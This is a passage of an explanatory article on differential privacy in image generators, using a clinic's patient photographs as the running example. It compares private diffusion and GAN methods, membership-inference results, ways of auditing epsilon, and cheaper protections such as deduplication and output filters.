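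The new method produced 50,000 faces of 64 pixels, based on CelebA and finished by a model trained on FFHQ's Flickr portraits. They had an FID of 25.67 with an $\varepsilon$ of at most 6.77. The best earlier method listed for comparison has an FID of 14.3 at an $\varepsilon$ of 10. The new method is therefore no clear improvement in quality, but it avoids private training.

It is unclear how much of each face comes from the private photographs. On CIFAR-10, sampling a smaller share of the private pictures improved both FID and privacy. Cheng and colleagues think this is because a smaller share weakens the private process before the public model takes over, which suggests that the public model produces much of the final image.

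Under this division of labour, the public model handles the late steps, when fine detail forms. This would protect a patient's mole well, but it would probably also lose the texture of her rash, and the clinic wants its students to see rashes.

The guarantee applies to a fixed number of pictures from this process. Every further picture adds to the total, and the clinic must keep the photographs to make more. The result also doesn't carry over to an ordinary diffusion model trained on the same photographs. Nobody can yet calculate how far one photograph changes such a model's output, so Cheng and colleagues worked with the average instead.

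### Do rare people lose the most?

The definition itself gives a reason to expect it. A generator trained without the only patient who has the blistering disease would never draw it. Setting that probability to zero in the inequality leaves

$$\Pr[\text{a picture shows the disease}] \leq \delta.$$

For the clinic, the limit is one picture in 43,000. A faithful generator would show the disease in about one in 5,000, so a private one must show it at least eight times less often. Raising $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because it only scales a probability that is zero. The limit loosens quickly when several patients have the disease.

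Clipping also reduces the influence of unusual patients' photographs on the model. A photograph that the model predicts badly tends to have a long gradient. If the gradient's length is ten times $C$, clipping removes nine tenths of it, while a typical photograph's gradient is shorter than $C$ and stays unchanged.

There is little direct evidence on faces. Gong and colleagues report recall, the measure of variety, for several earlier private methods. For DPDM, a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD alone, recall on CelebA was 0.15 at an $\varepsilon$ of 10 and rounded to zero at an $\varepsilon$ of 1. The share of generated faces that lay close to a real one was 60% at an $\varepsilon$ of 10 and 42% at an $\varepsilon$ of 1. DPDM therefore lost more variety than realism. Gong and colleagues also describe the variety of FETA-Pro's faces as a weakness.

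That doesn't show which people are missing from the synthetic images. Gong and colleagues warn that private synthetic images may inherit or amplify racial and gender bias, and they recommend fairness checks, but none of the FIDs and accuracies above compares one group with another. The clinic could check its own generator by calculating recall separately for patients with dark skin, or for those with each rare disease.

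### Why two generators with the same epsilon can leak differently

$\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on leakage, and a generator can leak much less. In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) trained private adversarial networks and diffusion models on handwritten digits with the same values of $\varepsilon$, then ran membership tests on both. They included two versions of the adversarial network, one with a fixed training schedule and one with an adaptive schedule.

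| $\varepsilon$ | Adversarial, fixed: AUC, FID | Adversarial, adaptive: AUC, FID | Diffusion: AUC, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.74, 5.1 | – | 0.75, 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.53, 39.7 | 0.51, 18.6 | 0.60, 14.1 |
| 5 | 0.50, 101.8 | 0.49, 34.1 | 0.55, 30.2 |
| 1 | 0.49, 183.2 | 0.48, 73.2 | 0.52, 72.9 |

At an $\varepsilon$ of 10, the test did little better than chance on the adversarial networks but reached an AUC of 0.60 on the diffusion model. The adaptive network leaked less than the diffusion model, and its images were only slightly worse. Even a weak privacy guarantee lowered the AUC for diffusion models from 0.75 to 0.60.

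Sebag and colleagues explain the gap by how each design uses the data. An adversarial network's generating half learns from real pictures only through the discriminator. A diffusion model learns from them directly, and its training formula gives extra weight to errors at low noise:

$$\lambda(\sigma) = \frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma_{\text{data}}^2}{(\sigma\, \sigma_{\text{data}})^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ is the typical spread of the pixel values. If the spread is 0.5, lowering the noise from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the weight from 8 to 404. A small change in the network then has a large effect on the training error, which makes one picture's influence easier to detect.

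The mathematical argument compares upper bounds on the leakage of the two designs, but a higher upper bound does not prove more leakage. The experiment tested diffusion models with a strong likelihood-ratio method and adversarial networks with a classifier trained on the discriminator's scores, so part of the gap may come from the tests. The second test also needs access to those scores, and a clinic would have no reason to publish its discriminator. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the difference between 0.52 and 0.49 could easily be chance. Somebody should repeat the comparison on faces before a clinic chooses an older design because of it.

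*SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at USENIX Security, makes a broader comparison. It covers the whole process, from training a generator on private pictures, through selecting from its output, to training a classifier on the generated pictures. It measures privacy risk with membership tests that work on any kind of generator, so methods that have an $\varepsilon$ can be compared with methods that have none.

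### What does a measured epsilon mean?

An $\varepsilon$ from a privacy accountant follows from a proof. Some auditors instead calculate $\varepsilon$ from a generator's output, which gives a number with a different meaning. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues examined four ways of doing this with face embeddings. They studied a tool that takes a photograph of a person and returns an altered face, and asked whether the returned faces show which of two people the tool was given. Their results therefore concern uploaded photographs rather than training data, but the statistical lesson applies to both.

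The four methods all compare embeddings of faces made from person A with embeddings of faces made from person B:

- The first divides the distance between the two average embeddings by the spread within each person's.
- The second looks at each of the 512 numbers separately, finds where one person's values are most over-represented, and adds up the 512 results.
- The third uses maximum mean discrepancy, a general measure of how far apart two sets of points are, and converts it into a value of $\varepsilon$.
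- The fourth trains a classifier to tell the two people apart and converts its error rates into a value of $\varepsilon$.

To check the methods, Zareian Jahromi and colleagues made artificial embeddings for which they knew the right answer. In one case both people had exactly the same distribution, so the true $\varepsilon$ was zero. These are the values that the methods returned:

| Method | 30 samples per person | 300 samples per person |
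|---|---|---|
| Distance between averages | 28.6 | 9.0 |
| Separate coordinates | 1,526 | 962 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Classifier, direct conversion | Infinite for 29 of 40 pairs | Infinite for 21 of 40 pairs |

The first method fails because two averages of 30 samples always differ a little by chance, and across 512 numbers these small differences add up. The classifier fails because, at a very strict threshold, it may flag one of A's faces and none of B's. Its false positive rate in the sample is then zero, and dividing by it gives an infinite $\varepsilon$, although the classifier is no better than chance overall.

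The third method's estimates barely rise when the true value does, although they look accurate when the true value is zero. The typical estimate was about a thousandth of the true value. Estimates also sometimes exceeded the true value, so they can't safely be used as a lower limit either.

Only a stricter version of the classifier method gives a valid lower limit. The auditor chooses the people, the classifier and the threshold with one part of the data, and then runs the test once on data kept in reserve. Instead of the observed error rates, the calculation uses the highest rates that are still plausible, $U_{\text{FP}}$ for false positives and $U_{\text{FN}}$ for false negatives:

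$$\varepsilon \geq \ln \frac{1 - \delta - U_{\text{FN}}}{U_{\text{FP}}}$$

This method gives valid but weak lower limits on $\varepsilon$. In the tests on real faces, a classifier that made no mistakes on 30 faces of each person could show only that $\varepsilon$ was at least 1.28, after correcting for testing 40 pairs. With ten faces of each person, even a perfect result could not raise the lower limit above zero. A lower limit of zero therefore means that the audit found no proof of leakage, and is not evidence of privacy.

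Auditing the training of a generator this way would take much more computation, because each trained generator counts as only one sample. If the clinic trained 30 generators with a patient's photograph and 30 without it, and a test sorted all 60 correctly, that would show with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.0. To show an $\varepsilon$ of at least 10, the test would have to sort about 81,000 generators of each kind without a mistake. An auditor would need a way to test many photographs in the same generator and to account for those results not being independent.

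### Cheaper measures without a guarantee

Most developers rely on measures against known kinds of copying instead of differential privacy. These measures usually degrade images less, but none of them limits what an attacker can learn.

Of the protections, removing duplicates from the training data reduces image quality and variety the least. A general collection loses little, since a second copy of a photograph adds no variety. A clinic has to be more careful, because pictures of the same rash before and after treatment may look like duplicates, and deleting one removes the comparison students were meant to make. Removing duplicates does not protect a patient with a single unusual photograph, and it leaves in place different photographs of the same face. Partial copies survive too, since Webster extracted them, under the name "template verbatims", from systems whose duplicates had already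 been removed.

An output filter compares each new picture with the training photographs and withholds any that come too close. A face filter with the false match rate of a passport gate would block almost every invented face, while a rate low enough to let them through would miss more real likenesses. The invented faces blocked would come mostly from groups whose members the recogniser confuses with one another, so the filter would reduce variety especially for children and some ethnic groups. The filter would still let through an invented face with a patient's birthmark. It can also leak information, because if the service refuses to make a picture only when it resembles a patient, the user can infer from a refusal that such a patient exists.

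Developers can also try to suppress memorised pictures by repairing the model itself, for example by deleting some of its weights. Unlike a filter, a repair still works after someone has downloaded the weights. But Di and colleagues found that copies of a picture's main subject, which in a portrait is the person, often survive such repairs. Repairs also require a list of pictures the model is known to have memorised, so they miss any that nobody has found. Training on noised photographs needs no such list, but it still lets fine detail through.

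Blocking names in prompts affects image quality the least, because it leaves the model unchanged. Users can no longer request images of public figures, and sometimes of ordinary people or characters who share their names. Blocking does little to protect private people, because models rarely connect their names with their faces. The clinic's captions might contain no names and still lead to a single patient. Blocking a name also doesn't remove the face from the model, since a memorised portrait can remain stable there without its caption.

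All four measures also leave the proportions of the training set visible. Hiding those takes a separate defence such as PriSampler.
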